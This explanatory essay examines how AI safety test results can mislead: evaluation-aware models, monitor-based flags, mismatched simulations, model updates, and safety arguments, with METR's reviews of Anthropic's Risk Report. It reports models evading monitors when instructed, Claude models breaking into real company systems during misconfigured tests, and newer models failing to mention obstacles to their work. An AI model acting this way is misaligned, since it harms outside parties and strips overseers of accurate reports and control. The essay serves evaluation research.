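When a model might behave differently because it recognises a test, the best remedy is to build the test from real work, which offers fewer clues than invented tasks. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on a simulation built from more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, and the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a monitor produced those flags, and OpenAI found in separate tests that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to. The drop is good evidence of improvement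 only if the monitor catches about the same share of misbehaviour from both models.

### Test environments that differ from the product

Simulated tools can differ from real ones in ways the testers haven't noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the open internet.

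Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four cases. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, one of which contained the fourth case, from January. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

The mistake affects what we can conclude from the behaviour, as well as who was harmed. An agent that breaks into a machine after being told it is simulated might not have broken into one it believed was real, so the failure may not occur in a product where the agent isn't told this. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts in its released products, which is normal for tests of a model's capabilities. OpenAI likewise runs most of its safety tests on the model alone. The released products may therefore be safer than such results suggest.

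The mail assistant's developer could have the opposite problem if her simulated mailbox returns every message in full, while the real service shortens long ones and cuts off the user's instruction to wait for approval. She can check for this by listing the differences between her simulation and the product, then running a small sample of scenarios in the product with a test account. She should also have a script try to reach the outside world from inside the simulation before she runs any agent there.

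### Updates that date a result

A test result applies to the version tested, and versions change quickly. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and added results for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22. Two weeks later, OpenAI updated the smaller models and published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with new sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment. GPT-6.2 followed on November 17.

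An update can make a model safer in one way and worse in another. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra. In two other tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If the mail assistant's developer had relied on the earlier model to report missing attachments, the update could have broken her product with little change in the overall safety scores.

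The tests also change over time. OpenAI revised some of its alignment evaluations within three weeks of the GPT-6 Astra launch and reported new scores for the same model. It also corrected a set of health results after finding a configuration error. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across system cards, because the graders, data and policies behind them may have changed.

The developer should test again after each update, as Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) recommend for red-teaming in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*. They add that success rates also vary from one session to the next, so the developer should run the old version again alongside the new one to help separate the update's effect from this variation. The report should state the versions of the model, the mechanism and the suite, and which changes to them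 would make the result out of date.

### The conclusions that survive

A failure in the suite is still good evidence against a claim that a safety mechanism works, despite almost all of these problems. Tuning to the suite, agents recognizing the test, and narrow sampling all tend to hide failures, so a failure that appears anyway is more convincing. The exception is a failure that the product couldn't have, because the test left out a safeguard or the simulation was wrong.

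Comparisons also remain valid if the conditions are equal. A suite may overstate how well two filters work and still correctly show which one stops more of its attacks. But using the same prompts doesn't always make conditions equal. The prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from attackers instructed to beat its earlier models. OpenAI notes that those models' lower scores are therefore expected, and part of GPT-6 Astra's lead must come from this choice of prompts.

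Comparisons of rare harms also need far more runs than most suites contain. Kaur calculates that an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent requires about 3,679 prompts for each of the two systems. By the same method, detecting the mail filter's invented fall from 30 to 6 percent would take about 31 runs with the filter on and 31 with it off.

A test suite can detect regressions without being representative, so developers have a reason to keep old tests even after every recent model passes them. OpenAI retired two of its prompt-injection evaluations because recent models had reached the top of the scale. Such tests can't show further improvement, but they could still reveal a regression.

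A developer can also make a positive claim, as long as she states its limits. For the 720 attempts, she could defend this claim: "In Claude Code 2.1.205 with Opus 5 in auto mode, none of the 72 injection scenarios succeeded in any of ten attempts. For similar scenarios from the same source, the success rate is probably below about 4 percent. The attacks were optimized against an older model and not adapted to this one." This is less impressive than "zero successful attacks", but customers can use it to decide whether they need more testing. A company whose agents read only internal documents might find it sufficient, while one whose agents browse the open web would also want an adaptive test.

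Kaur proposes a reporting form with 22 entries for this purpose. The entries include the threat model, the unit that counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the correlation between repeats, and how often the same attack procedure breaks a system known to be weak. Developers already have the information for most entries when they finish a test, except for the comparison with a weak system and a few others like it.

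### Test results as part of a safety argument

A decision to release an agent usually depends on more than one test. Developers increasingly write a safety argument, which explains why a system is safe enough for a stated use and gives the evidence for each step. Test results are part of that evidence, and combining them can introduce new errors.

Suppose one test shows that the mail assistant obeys 5 percent of injections, and another shows that the filter misses 6 percent. If the two failures are independent, the developer can multiply these rates and expect 0.3 percent of injections to cause a leak. But the rate could be as high as 5 percent if the assistant obeys the same messages that the filter misses. An injection that looks like an ordinary office request may well get past the filter and be obeyed, so the developer has to test the assistant and the filter together.

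Many tests can also share one weakness. If a model follows a single strategy whenever it recognizes a test, fifty clean results may provide hardly more evidence than one, because the same strategy produced them all. Kaur makes this point with a theorem from information theory, but leaves open how to combine different kinds of evidence in a safety argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a long argument of this kind. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, which Anthropic supports partly with its alignment tests. Two more are about whether monitoring, isolation and other mechanisms would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. Anthropic considers this likely for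 some forms of misalignment but only "somewhat likely" for the most pervasive hidden form. It lists as a limitation of the whole argument that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic had correctly concluded that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

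So a reviewer can accept the conclusion of a safety argument while giving little weight to the tests in it. In simplified form, a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, that tries to, and that gets past the mechanisms:

$$\Pr[\text{catastrophe}] = \Pr[\text{able}] \times \Pr[\text{tries} \mid \text{able}] \times \Pr[\text{mechanisms fail} \mid \text{able, tries}].$$

If the first factor is close to zero, the product is small even when the evidence for the other two is poor. As models become more capable, the first factor grows and the argument has to depend more on the other two. Adversarial tests of safety mechanisms are supposed to estimate the last factor, but they estimate something else if they don't meet its condition, because the model is weaker or isn't trying to get past the mechanism.

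Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing. Some examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more access for its next review, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research too much. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
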